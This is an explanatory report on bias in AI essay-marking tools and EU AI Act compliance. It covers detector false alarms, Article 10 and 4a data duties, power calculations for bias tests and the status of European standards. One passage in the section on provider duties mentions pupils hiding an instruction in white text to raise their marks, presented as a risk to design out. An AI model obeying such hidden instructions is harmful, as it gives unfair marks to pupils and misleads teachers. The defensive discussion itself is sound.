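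Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools, disputes that the problem is general. After the 2023 study, it reported a significant difference between native and non-native writers only for texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). If that is correct, schools could avoid most of the unfairness by not checking short answers. But Turnitin was reporting on its own product, and the independent results are for detectors from 2023, so schools can't learn from either how the current version affects their pupils.

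Another weakness of the 2023 finding is that the two groups of writers differed in age, task and topic as well as in language. *Style as a Confound* (2026) argues that high detector scores for non-native writers may reflect their subject, the conventions of their discipline or their personal habits. It therefore compares original and language-edited versions of the same academic texts, which keeps the author and the content constant. Genre clearly has some effect, since human-written literature reviews are particularly prone to false alarms, presumably because they are so formulaic.

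Autistic pupils may be at risk as well as non-native writers. Research on autistic writers began with anecdotes of both people and detectors mistaking their style for a chatbot's. A plagiarism checker can show the copied source, but a detector can give only a probability, so a wrongly accused pupil of any background has nothing to check the result against, and neither does the teacher.

### Other languages and finished products

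The studies agree most that models react to how students write in English, especially in essays, and that they change their feedback or advice when given information about a student's background. Gender has had little effect on marks. Otherwise, the size of a difference, and sometimes its direction, depends on the model, the wording of the request and how much information the model has about the student. Most of the models tested are older than those a vendor would choose today, so even tests with reassuring results need to be repeated on the current version.

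Almost all of this evidence concerns English, though a little comes from French and German. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) compared automated systems with human markers on essays for a French language certificate. The systems did better than the human markers on every measure. When both moved to a second set of essays, the human markers became less accurate and the systems improved slightly. This consistency is an advantage, because a pupil's mark should not depend on who reads the essay, but it does not show that the systems treat groups equally, since a marker can be consistently unfair. The systems' errors seemed related to how many vocabulary mistakes a candidate made.

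For German, *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026) points to an experiment by Schaller and others on fairness towards school students with different cognitive abilities. The researchers trained some systems on essays by only stronger or only weaker students. Yang and colleagues report that these systems showed no bias but were much less accurate for the group missing from their training. A vendor could create the same problem by fine-tuning a tool on essays from academically selective schools and selling it to all schools.

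There is even less evidence on the finished marking tools that schools buy. A vendor's instructions, marking scheme and fine-tuning can reduce a model's bias or add to it, so a test of the model alone is only a starting point. Common Sense Media tested finished products, but it tested them on behaviour plans, in English. Mühlhoff's studies of German marking tools did not compare groups of pupils. A German school that wants to know how an essay tool marks pupils who speak Turkish or Arabic at home will have to ask the vendor, which may never have tested this.

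## Whether bias testing is feasible

The AI Act does not yet require a vendor to find out how its essay-marking tool grades pupils who speak Turkish or Arabic at home. From 2 December 2027, vendors of new tools will have to look for bias before selling them. How well they can do this depends largely on how many essays they can get from each group of pupils and how small a difference they want to detect.

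### What the law requires

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere et al., 2026) turns Article 10 of the Act, which covers data, into a checklist for a hiring tool built on another company's model. The tool's provider is in much the same position as the essay vendor. The provider must examine its data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. It must also suit the setting where people will use the system, so essays by US eighth-graders would be poor test data for a tool sold to Slovene secondary schools.

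Article 10 does not specify how many essays are enough. One of the checklist's 488 questions is whether the test sample is large enough for statistically significant results within each group. Another is whether the provider has tested that accuracy does not differ significantly between groups. On its own, that second question would be easier to satisfy with a small sample, because a test on 30 pupils rarely finds a significant difference. The European standard on bias or the Commission could set a minimum sample size. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), separate guidelines on the high-risk requirements will follow.

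The bias duties in Article 10 concern a system's data more than the marks it produces. *It's complicated* (2025), an analysis of the Act's fairness rules, contrasts these duties with Article 15(4), which covers biased outputs, but only for systems that keep learning after sale. A vendor could therefore have well-balanced data and still sell a tool that marks one group too low.

Other provisions largely close this gap. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the technical documentation must state the system's accuracy for specific groups. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before sale, using metrics chosen in advance, and to consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18. No article requires providers to compare marks by group, but a provider could hardly meet all these requirements without doing so.

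### Vendors that only write prompts

If a system is developed without "techniques involving the training of AI models", Article 10(6) applies the data duties only to its test data. A vendor that only writes prompts does no training itself, but it uses a model that has been extensively trained.

The definitions favour the vendor. The text that Eduverse reproduces defines training data as data used to fit a system's "learnable parameters", and writing a prompt does not change any parameters. Article 10(6) also refers to the development of the system, which is the vendor's work, not to the earlier development of the model. Punzi and colleagues apply Article 10 only to test data for their hiring tool, which uses a model without fine-tuning.

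A court would probably apply the exemption in Article 10(6) to a vendor that only writes prompts, though this is far from certain. Without the exemption, vendors would have to vouch for data they have never seen and usually cannot obtain. The argument against applying it is that it fits rule-based software better, since no part of such software comes from training. If writing prompts were enough to qualify, the vendor would not have to examine the data that shaped the marks most. The developer might not have to either, because its duties under the model chapter are mainly to document the data.

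A vendor that fine-tunes a model on 5,000 marked essays is clearly using a training technique, so at least those essays must meet the quality criteria. This gives vendors a reason to avoid fine-tuning, even when a balanced set of essays would make the marks fairer.

Vendors also need to keep test data separate from the essays they use to improve a prompt. If a vendor tries 20 prompts on 300 essays and keeps the best one, those essays resemble what the Act calls validation data, which is used to tune a system. Test data must provide an "independent evaluation", so the vendor needs other essays for testing. Article 9 requires testing, so a vendor cannot avoid the duty by having no test data.

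### Using sensitive data to look for bias

A tester has to know who belongs to each group to compare them, but data protection law restricts the use of some of this information. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) examines the Act's original solution, Article 10(5), which allowed providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The July 2026 amendment replaced it with Article 4a, which also covers deployers and the providers of other AI systems and models.

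Article 4a already applies because the European Union wanted providers to be able to start looking for bias before the high-risk rules take effect. For deployers and for systems that are not high-risk, the article gives permission but imposes no duty. Providers of high-risk systems will be obliged to detect bias under Article 10, but the amendment itself creates no such obligation, as the law firm Orrick notes in *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

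The processing must be strictly necessary and meet six conditions, on top of ordinary data protection law:

| Condition | What it means for the essay tool |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective | The vendor cannot collect pupils' ethnic origin for a test that works with invented names |
| Technical limits on re-use, and up-to-date security | Codes replace names, and staff cannot copy the records into other projects |
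| Strict, documented access controls | Only authorised staff bound by confidentiality see the records |
| No transfer to other parties or access by them | The vendor must not send pupils' ethnic origin to the model developer along with the essays |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | The vendor may have no records left when it next changes the model |
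| Records of why the processing was necessary | The vendor must explain why, for example, invented essays were not enough |

The conditions apply only to what data protection law calls special categories of data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health. A diagnosis of dyslexia probably counts as health data. Sex, age and family income are not special categories, so a vendor can test for differences between boys and girls under the ordinary rules. First language is not one either, but it can reveal ethnic origin, so a careful vendor would treat it as sensitive.

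### How to measure a gap

Suppose human examiners and the tool mark the same essays out of 20, and the marks have a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of 3.

| Group | Average human mark | Average tool mark | Tool minus human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-language writers | 11.0 | 10.4 | −0.6 |
| Other pupils | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 |

The tool's marks for the two groups are 2.1 apart, but the examiners' marks are already 1.5 apart. The tool has added 0.6 marks. Dividing a difference between averages by the standard deviation gives the standardised mean difference, which makes it possible to compare exams with different scales:

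d = (−0.6 − 0) ÷ 3 = −0.2

Even half of that can matter. If marks follow a bell curve and half of a group would score above a grade boundary, lowering the whole group's marks by 0.1 standard deviations would reduce that share to 46%.

A vendor can also measure how often the tool agrees with the examiners in each group, for example by counting the essays on which they are no more than one mark apart. A more refined measure is the quadratic weighted kappa, which gives large disagreements more weight:

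κ = 1 − (average squared disagreement ÷ average squared disagreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than if someone had shuffled the marks among the essays.

Kappa can make a tool look unfair when it is not. Suppose the tool is always exactly one mark away from the examiners, equally often above and below. In a group whose marks have a standard deviation of 3, the squared disagreement expected by chance is about 2 × 3² = 18, so kappa is about 0.94. In a group whose marks have a standard deviation of 1, the expected disagreement is about 2 and kappa falls to 0.5, although the errors are the same size. Agreement also does not show whether the tool's errors raise or lower a group's marks, so a vendor should report the standardised mean difference alongside it.

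### How many students a test needs

Researchers commonly design a test so that it has an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of a chosen size (80% power) and a 5% chance of reporting a gap where there is none (the 5% level). For two groups of equal size, the number of students needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.960 + 0.842)² × (σ ÷ δ)²

where δ is the gap, σ is the standard deviation of whatever the test compares, and the two fixed numbers come from the 5% level and the 80% power. For a gap of 0.1 standard deviations, σ ÷ δ is 10, so n = 2 × 7.85 × 100 = 1,570.

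The groups are seldom equal. If one group makes up a share p of all students, the total number needed is

N = 7.85 × (σ ÷ δ)² ÷ (p × (1 − p))

With a 10% group, N = 785 ÷ 0.09, or about 8,700 students, of whom about 870 belong to the group.

A school cannot choose how many pupils it has, so it needs to know the smallest gap it could detect:

smallest gap = 2.80 × σ × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

For a school of 1,000 pupils with a group of 100, the smallest detectable gap is 2.80 × √(1/100 + 1/900), or about 0.3 standard deviations (0.9 marks on the 20-point scale). In the English department whose rights assessment covered 240 pupils, it is about 0.5 standard deviations (1.5 marks) for the 35 second-language writers and 0.75 (2.2 marks) for the 15 pupils with dyslexia. Teachers may well have already noticed a gap that large.

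These figures are based on the spread of the marks themselves. A test that compares the tool's marks with human marks needs fewer students, because it removes much of the variation between strong and weak writers. If both sets of marks have the same spread and a correlation of r, the differences between them have a standard deviation of √(2 × (1 − r)) times that of the marks. With a correlation of 0.8, this factor is 0.63, and the test needs 40% as many students, which is about 630 in each of two equal groups, or 3,500 in all if one group makes up 10% of the students. However, people have to mark every essay, which takes 210 hours for 1,260 essays at ten minutes each.

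Finding no significant gap in such a test does not show that the tool is fair. In the school of 1,000, the 95% confidence interval for a comparison of marks would extend about 0.2 standard deviations either side of the result, so the real gap could be 0.2 even if the measured gap were zero. If there were no real gap, a vendor would need about 1,710 students in each group to have an 80% chance of showing that the gap is smaller than 0.1 standard deviations. Schools should therefore ask for the confidence interval as well as whether the gap was significant.

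### Why the name-swap test is cheaper

A name-swap test compares two marks for the same essay under different names, so differences in ability between students cancel out. The number of essays needed is

n = 7.85 × (σ_d ÷ δ)²

where σ_d is the standard deviation of the differences between the two marks for each essay. If it is 0.3 on a scale where the marks themselves have a standard deviation of 1, detecting a gap of 0.1 takes 7.85 × 9, or about 71 essays. The vendor needs 142 marks from the tool, no human marks and no records of anyone's background.

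The value of 0.3 is an assumption, and the value will be higher for a tool that often gives the same text different marks. At 0.6, the test needs 283 essays. The vendor can reduce this number by having the tool mark each version several times and averaging the results.

The test is easy to run because it checks only whether changing the name changes the mark. A tool that fails is definitely faulty, because no marking scheme awards marks for a student's name. Every vendor whose tool sends names to the model should run this test. Vendors should not present a pass as proof that the tool treats groups fairly, because the test doesn't measure how the tool responds to different ways of writing.

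Rewriting essays in another style brings the test closer to that larger question. This requires a similar number of essays if the differences vary as little, but someone has to check each rewritten essay.

### When nobody has recorded the groups

Comparing real groups requires records that often do not exist. A school usually knows its pupils' sex and age, and may know who gets extra time in exams, but many European schools do not record ethnic origin. Article 4a lets a vendor or school process such data but does not oblige pupils or parents to provide it. If the vendor asks for volunteers, those who answer may differ from those who do not.

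Guessing pupils' backgrounds from their names is a poor substitute for knowing them. If one guess in ten is wrong in each of two equal groups, the measured gap shrinks to 80% of the real one, and the number of pupils needed to detect it rises from 1,570 to about 2,450 per group. The vendor would also create new sensitive data about children, some of it false.

Where records exist, pooling data from several schools makes the sample large enough. Nine schools of 1,000 pupils each would be enough to detect a gap of 0.1 for a group making up 10% of pupils, and four would be enough if people had marked all the essays and the correlation was 0.8. Article 10(3) allows a combination of data sets to meet the requirements. But Article 4a forbids other parties from receiving or accessing the sensitive data, and a strict reading would prevent the schools from sending pupils' ethnic origin to a vendor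 or to each other.

The schools can get round this by sharing only summary figures. Each would run the same small program on its own computers to compare the tool's marks with the human marks and report three figures for each group: the number of essays, the average difference and its spread. The vendor can calculate the overall gap from these figures without seeing any pupil's record. Recital 69 of the Act, which Punzi and colleagues reproduce, favours technology that brings the algorithm to the data in this way. A school with only two or three pupils in a group would have to leave that group out, because an average for so few pupils reveals too much about each.

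### When the human marks are biased

Examiners' biases can hide a tool's bias or make a fair tool look unfair. If examiners mark second-language writers 0.2 standard deviations too low, a tool that marks these pupils correctly will appear biased in their favour.

The law addresses this in Recital 67, which requires the labels in a data set, here the human marks, to be as free of errors as possible. Punzi and colleagues ask providers whether several people labelled the data, and how they dealt with disagreements and accounted for subjective judgements in older records.

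Two examiners who mark typed essays without names, and without seeing each other's marks, cannot react to a pupil's identity or handwriting. This is worth doing, but it doubles the marking time for the 1,260 essays from 210 to 420 hours. It also does not remove a shared dislike of non-native phrasing, which typing leaves unchanged. To address that, the vendor needs either the rewriting test, which requires no human marks, or examiners who mark only whether each required point appears in the essay. A vendor that gets similar results from both methods has much better evidence than one that relies on either alone.

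### When there are too many groups

A vendor that compares 20 groups with everyone else, each at the 5% level, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the comparisons are independent (1 − 0.95²⁰). The simplest correction is to divide 5% by 20 and test each group at the 0.25% level. Detecting a gap of 0.1 then requires about 2,990 students in each of two equal groups, up from 1,570.

Testing for bias against combinations of groups is harder still. Suppose half of all pupils are girls, 15% write in a second language and 6% have dyslexia, and these characteristics are unrelated. Girls who write in a second language and have dyslexia then make up 0.45% of pupils. Detecting a gap of 0.1 for them would take about 175,000 pupils, which only a national exam could supply.

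A company with three employees cannot reasonably be expected to do this, however "sufficiently representative" is interpreted. It would be more realistic to require vendors to choose a few main groups before testing, based on where published evidence and the makeup of the school's own pupils suggest a risk. They would report results for the other groups with wide uncertainty intervals and without drawing a conclusion about bias. Vendors can still run name-swap and rewriting tests for many small groups, because those tests do not need large numbers of pupils from each group.

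### When the model changes

A bias test result may no longer hold once the developer replaces the model or the vendor rewrites the prompt. Punzi and colleagues ask providers how often they reassess bias as models change, but the Act sets no interval for reassessment.

Re-testing after an update costs much less than the original test if the vendor has kept the essays, the human marks and the group records. Nobody has to mark the essays again, so the vendor pays only for computing. The vendor compares the marks that the old and new versions give the same essays. If the differences between the two versions' marks have a standard deviation of 0.3, about 140 essays from each of two groups are enough to detect whether the update has widened the gap between the groups by 0.1. A vendor could do this before every release.

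The deletion rule in Article 4a makes repeated bias testing harder. A vendor must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected a bias, but it needs the same data to check whether the next version brings the bias back. The vendor could argue that correction is not complete while the tool keeps changing, but that would be a very loose reading of the rule. It could keep properly anonymised essays with group labels, because these are no longer personal data. However, pupils' essays are hard to anonymise because they may mention a family, a village or an illness.

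### Shared test sets

Exam boards could solve several of these problems at once. A national board may hold tens of thousands of scripts with marks from trained examiners, and it often knows candidates' sex, age and special arrangements. It could choose 5,000 scripts, remove personal details, have two examiners mark each one again and keep the set secret. Vendors would submit their tools, and the board would run the scripts through them and publish the results by group.

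The test essays need to stay secret because vendors could otherwise adjust their prompts to them, and published essays may end up in a model's training data. The developer would also need to assure the board that it does not keep or train on essays sent through its API. A public set is still better than nothing. The set of TOEFL essays that Gayed used has an average of 1,100 essays per first language, enough to detect a gap of about 0.12 standard deviations between speakers of two languages, although the published marks are too coarse for a precise comparison.

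Recital 68 supports the idea in general terms, saying that providers and other relevant bodies should be able to use high-quality data sets. But it gives vendors no right to exam boards' scripts, and the Act does not require the boards to offer them. Governments would probably have to pay for the first sets. They could also use the regulatory sandboxes, supervised environments for testing new AI systems, which national authorities must have running by 2 August 2027. That is only four months before the high-risk rules apply, so vendors should start testing without waiting for a sandbox.

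A shared test set can't show whether a tool is fair in every use. A tool that marks final exams fairly may not do the same for coursework or younger pupils' work, and one country's test set is of little use for checking bias in another language. Each board would have to state clearly which uses its results cover.

### Who can run which test

Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, argues that the criteria for assigning duties should include control over a risk and the capability to deal with it. For bias testing, control and capability often lie with different organisations. The vendor controls the tool but lacks the pupils' records. An exam board has those records, but it has no duty under the Act unless it provides or uses a high-risk system itself.

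| Test | Best placed to run it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in the model's training data | Developer | Vendors cannot check the result |
| Name swap | Vendor; a school can repeat it | Narrow question |
| Rewriting in another style | Vendor, with teachers | Keeping the content the same |
| Comparison with human marks by group | Exam board or ministry | Numbers, records and fair marks |
| Re-test after an update | Vendor or exam board | Keeping the group records |
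| General drift at one school | School | Teachers' time |

Teichmann describes model cards, which are standard summaries of a model's features that include results for subgroups. These would help a vendor choose a model, but the Code's documentation form has no field for them. Schnurr suggests that suppliers share any available results of bias assessments and any known gaps in their data.

A school's own checks are better at detecting a general drift in marks than a gap between groups. The English department's blind-marked sample of 192 essays could reveal a drift as small as about 0.13 standard deviations, or 0.4 marks, if the correlation is 0.8. For its roughly 28 second-language essays, the smallest detectable gap is nearly three times as large. The department should use the sample to check the overall level of the marks, and pass its figures for each group to the vendor or a pool.

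A joint purchasing contract could require the vendor to report sample sizes and uncertainty intervals with its results for each group. It could also require the vendor to repeat the tests before each new version reaches pupils, if the developer gives enough notice. The buyer could also check the vendor's figures if the contract let it run its own essays through the tool.

A school that has become the provider of its own "Essay Marker" can run a name-swap test in an afternoon, but it has too few pupils and examiners to compare groups properly, and no vendor it can ask to do so. Unless it can use a shared test set, it will struggle to document how accurate the assistant is for the groups it teaches.

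## Standards and proof of compliance

From 2 December 2027, before a new essay tool goes on sale or into use, its vendor must have accuracy figures ready for each group of pupils, document the tool, decide for itself whether the tool complies with the AI Act, and sign a declaration that it does. No outside body has to check the tool first. Technical standards are meant to show vendors how to do this, but only one of the main standards is finished.

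### What the provider must prepare

Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, an overview for education vendors, lists the requirements in Articles 8 to 17, beginning with risk management throughout the tool's life. Under Article 9, the vendor must identify foreseeable risks, including those from misuse. It must first remove or reduce each risk through design where that is technically feasible, then add controls for what remains, and then give teachers the information and training they need. For example, if pupils can raise their marks by hiding an instruction in white text, the vendor should make the tool delete invisible text. Because this fix is easy, a warning in the manual would not be enough.

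The technical documentation must describe how the vendor developed the tool, including which outside model it used and how it integrated or modified that model. The standing instructions also belong in the documentation, since they are often the vendor's main design decision. The documentation also contains signed and dated test reports and a plan for monitoring the tool after sale. The vendor must keep the documentation for ten years. Small companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission must provide.

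The vendor has to build some requirements into the tool. The tool must record events automatically. It must also let the teacher who oversees it understand its limits, reject or change its output, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. A screen that shows only a mark and an "accept" button would probably fail this requirement. Article 15 requires the tool to be appropriately accurate throughout its life and to withstand errors and attacks. The vendor must state in the instructions for use how accurate the tool is and how that accuracy was measured.

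Article 17 requires the vendor to have a quality management system, a set of written procedures covering 13 matters, such as design, testing, data, suppliers, incident reports and staff responsibilities. The procedures can be scaled to the company's size, but a vendor with three employees must still write them, as must a university that builds its own grader.

### A self-assessment with no outside check

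Article 43(2) prescribes self-assessment for education and most other listed areas. Under Annex VI, the provider verifies three things:

1. Its quality management system complies with Article 17.
2. The technical documentation shows that the system meets the high-risk requirements.
3. The way it developed the system, and the way it monitors the system after sale, match the documentation.

Notified bodies, the independent organisations that member states authorise to assess products such as medical devices, have no role in this procedure. However, a notified body must assess exam software that also falls under the Act's biometric entries if its provider has not fully applied harmonised standards.

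A vendor that finds its tool compliant signs an EU declaration of conformity, taking sole responsibility for that finding. It then affixes the CE marking, which can be digital for software, and registers the tool in the EU database. The public entry includes the tool's intended purpose, a short description of how it works, and its instructions for use. The instructions must include the tool's accuracy, so a school could compare two vendors' figures in the database before speaking to either. The CE marking shows only that the vendor has declared the tool compliant, as it does on many toys, though a head teacher may take it as proof that a laboratory has tested the tool.

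Recital 125 of the Act justifies self-assessment on the grounds that professional certifiers have experience with product safety but little with AI systems of this kind. The legislators therefore limited the certifiers' role "at least in an initial phase". There are also practical reasons for self-assessment. Outside assessment would add cost and delay, perhaps at every major change of model, and this would burden small vendors most. Authorities can still inspect a tool after it goes on sale.

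But a vendor that assesses its own tool has a financial interest in the result, and its customers cannot easily tell whether it judged well. Unfair marking is harder to notice than a broken projector, so a school may never discover that a tool takes half a mark from second-language writers. The pupils affected did not choose the tool. An authority that inspects tools after sale will also normally find a fault only once the tool has marked real work.

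Assessors' inexperience is a convincing reason not to require outside assessment in education for now, because a notified body would have no agreed measure of fair marking and would mostly read the vendor's paperwork. Testing the tool on a secret set of essays would reveal more, and an exam board could do that without being a notified body. The Commission can extend outside assessment to education later through a delegated act, without reopening the whole law.

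### What a harmonised standard does

The Act's requirements are general. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure or method. A harmonised standard is a European standard, written at the Commission's request, that turns such a requirement into procedures a company can follow. Once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the Official Journal, anyone who follows it has a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers. An authority that doubts the tool must then show why the tool does not meet them. Standards are voluntary, but a vendor that complies in another way must prove itself that its tool meets the requirements.

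Two private associations of national standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards for the AI Act through a joint committee called JTC 21. The process has several steps:

1. The Commission requests standards. It did so in 2023 and revised the request in 2025.
2. A working group drafts a standard and sends it to the Commission for comment.
3. National standards bodies vote and comment in a public enquiry. This lasted 12 weeks for the quality management standard, according to Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*.
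4. The working group deals with the comments, and the national bodies normally hold a formal vote.
5. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
6. The Commission checks whether the text accurately reflects the law, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, and publishes the reference if it does.

Anyone in a member country can comment during the enquiry without belonging to a standards body, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). A teachers' union or an exam board could therefore object to a draft. The work before that stage is much harder to follow. The Commission has said that JTC 21's minutes cannot be shared widely with the public for data protection and copyright reasons. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudswoman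 Teresa Anjinho calls for more openness. Her request is reasonable because the standards will largely determine what the law means in practice.

### Where the standards stand

The table gives the latest known status of each standard in early December 2026. The letters "prEN" mark a draft.

| Number | Title | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286:2026 | Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes | Published; reference in the Official Journal since 14 October 2026 |
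| prEN 18228 | AI Risk Management | Draft; German enquiry ended on 11 November 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems | Draft; German edition dated November 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets in AI | Draft; enquiry planned for September 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | AI trustworthiness framework – Part 1: Logging | Draft; enquiry from May 2026 |
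| prEN 18229-2 | AI trustworthiness framework – Part 2: Transparency | In development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | AI trustworthiness framework – Part 3: Human oversight | In development in July 2026 |

Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, records that CEN and CENELEC adopted the quality management standard on 12 July 2026 and that the Commission cited it in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Older documents still describe it as a draft. The titles of the trustworthiness series come from Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet from July. Earlier plans had only two parts, one on logging, transparency and human oversight and the other on accuracy and robustness. The July list has no part on accuracy, the subject on which an essay vendor most needs guidance. The list covers only major standards, so work on accuracy may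 be continuing under another number.

A separate draft, ISO/IEC 23282, may fill some of the gap. It explains how to choose, apply and interpret measures of quality for systems that process language, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). It was also still in development in July.

The one finished standard gives a vendor limited protection. The table of legal provisions in its enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), covers the quality management duties in Article 17(1), monitoring after sale, and the basic duty to keep technical documentation. A vendor could follow the whole standard and still have no presumption that the marks its system gives are accurate or fair. Even the presumption on quality management may be disputed, because the European Commission's 2025 request describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15.

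### How the delay moved the deadline

The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025, well over a year before the high-risk rules were due to apply. None were ready by October 2025. CEN and CENELEC then allowed JTC 21 to skip the formal vote on any draft that passed its enquiry, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They also set up a smaller group to finish the most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus.

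The quality management standard was the first draft to reach an enquiry after that decision, and it failed. When voting closed in January 2026, it had too little support both by number of countries and by population, and the committee had 1,288 comments to answer. The shortcut therefore could not apply, and the standard needed a formal vote. CEN and CENELEC adopted it three weeks before the original deadline of 2 August.

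The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) lists the late standards as one of the reasons for the July amendment (recital 2). The Commission had proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support, with December 2027 as the latest date. The legislators chose a fixed date instead, which is easier to plan for but means the rules will apply even if the standards are late again.

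iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18229-1* lists 30 May 2027 as the forecast publication date for the logging standard. The Commission cited the quality management standard 94 days after its adoption. At the same pace, it would cite the logging standard around 1 September 2027, leaving vendors three months to comply. The bias draft is further behind. The quality management standard took about 11 months from the start of its enquiry to its citation, so if the bias enquiry began in November 2026, the Commission would cite that standard in October 2027.

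A draft that passes its enquiry could move faster if JTC 21 skips the formal vote, but JTC 21 would then deal with the enquiry comments only in the next version. An exam board might correctly point out that a requirement does not work for essays and still see that requirement in the published text.

If standards are late or poor, the Act lets the Commission adopt common specifications, its own technical rules, which confer the same presumption. In October 2026, the Commission proposed clearer deadlines for the standards it requests and clearer rules on when to use common specifications, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Vendors should not rely on these changes for 2027, since they are only proposed.

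### What the bias standard would ask of the vendor

DIN, the German standards body, describes its draft *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026) as a document on how to assess and treat bias. It covers bias in any data used to build or assess a system, and bias that results from design choices such as the algorithm. Only the draft's scope is freely available, and the full text must be bought.

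The standard covers bias that the provider and deployer do not want "according to their specification of the AI system". If a vendor specifies that its tool for marking history essays should assess only knowledge and argument, lower marks for non-native phrasing are clearly unwanted. If it specifies "overall quality of writing", the vendor could describe the same lower marks as intended. That could take the bias outside the standard, although discrimination law would still apply.

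The scope of the bias standard mentions no threshold for an acceptable gap between groups, and the related standards suggest it will have none. The risk management draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*. Under the quality management draft, providers would define their own numerical limits, or other verifiable measures, for passing a test. If the bias standard follows this pattern, one essay vendor could accept a gap of 0.1 standard deviations and another a gap of 0.3, and both could claim to follow the standard.

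It makes sense to leave unfairness thresholds out of a standard that has to work for essays, job applications and credit scores, because no single figure would suit them all. But without a threshold, the company selling the tool decides how much unfairness is tolerable. *Standardised bias?*, a critique in an internet policy journal, questions whether standards bodies have the legitimacy to settle matters of fundamental rights. A sensible compromise would be a general standard on method, with education ministries or exam boards setting the limits for marking. Until those limits exist, a school should ask the vendor which limit it chose and why.

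The scope covers data used "to build" a system, which would include the developer's training data if a provider had to examine every earlier stage. The essay vendor cannot examine that data, but it can examine its own test essays, any essays used for fine-tuning, and the marks that the finished tool gives. Whether that will be enough depends on the full requirements and on how the exemption for systems developed without training applies to vendors that only write prompts.

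Following the bias standard alone may also not give a vendor a presumption of conformity with the Act. In the 2025 quality management draft, CEN-CENELEC lists it as a supporting standard and explains that the data quality standard refers to it to cover the Act's rules on detecting and correcting bias. A vendor would then need to follow both standards, and the data quality standard also sets requirements for collecting and preparing training data.

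### When the main component belongs to someone else

Product standards work best when a manufacturer controls its product. A toy company can test a sample of screws, reject a bad batch, and expect the screws in a finished toy to stay the same. A company that sells essay-marking software rents the AI model that produces the marks, cannot inspect its inner workings, and may have to replace it when the developer retires it.

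The 2025 draft of the quality management standard requires the vendor to control its suppliers. The vendor must set criteria for choosing them, monitor their performance, and keep records. It must also ensure that whatever they supply remains "within the control of its quality management system". The draft suggests telling suppliers about any checks the vendor plans to carry out at their premises. Such checks are normal in manufacturing, but a vendor with three employees will not inspect the data centres of a supplier like Google. It can realistically control the model only by testing its output, contracting for a fixed version, and keeping a second model ready.

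The draft is more helpful on changes. The vendor must identify and review planned and unintended changes, and must validate the system before release even when a modification is not substantial. The draft also recommends linking each version of the tool to the model version it uses. If the developer alters the model without changing its name in the API, the vendor could unknowingly breach its duty to validate. Running the same 100 essays through the tool every night would be an inexpensive way to detect such a change.

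A vendor can also describe future changes in advance. The draft allows it to document expected changes, a step-by-step procedure, the test data, and the limits for accepting the result. For the essay tool, the procedure might read:

1. Run 500 stored essays through the old and new models.
2. Accept the new model only if the average mark moves by less than 0.2 out of 20 and no group's average moves by more than 0.3 relative to the others.
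3. Tell schools the result two weeks before the switch.

These limits are invented, and the vendor would need enough essays from each group to apply them. It is unclear whether an authority would accept such a plan for a model that does not yet exist, because the draft covers these plans mainly for continuous learning, though it also mentions "other situations". The vendor can still commit in advance to a test that any new model must pass before it is sold, even without being able to predict how that model will behave, and this seems close enough to the draft's purpose. Given the number of comments on the draft, the published standard may differ on these points, so vendors should check the final text.

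### Certificates and labels

Some vendors may show schools a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI within an organisation. The certificate means that an auditor has examined the company's procedures, but not necessarily how the tool marks students' work. According to ETUC, this standard is not intended to become a harmonised standard under the Act, even though CEN and CENELEC planned to adopt it. The certificate is useful evidence that a vendor is organised, and much of the work can be reused for EN 18286, but it gives no presumption of conformity.

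None of the major standards on Portail Qualité's list is specific to education, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) confirms that the quality management standard is not tied to any sector. ISO/IEC 26200, an international project approved by February 2026, will define test methods and ways of reducing bias for large language models in several fields, including education. The UK government has published product standards for AI in schools, but they have no legal effect under the Act.

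Private quality labels for educational software likewise cannot replace the vendor's self-assessment, although the tests behind them may be worth including in the technical documentation. Before relying on a label, a school should find out whether the certifier tested the tool on pupils' work or only read the vendor's answers to a questionnaire.

### What compliance costs

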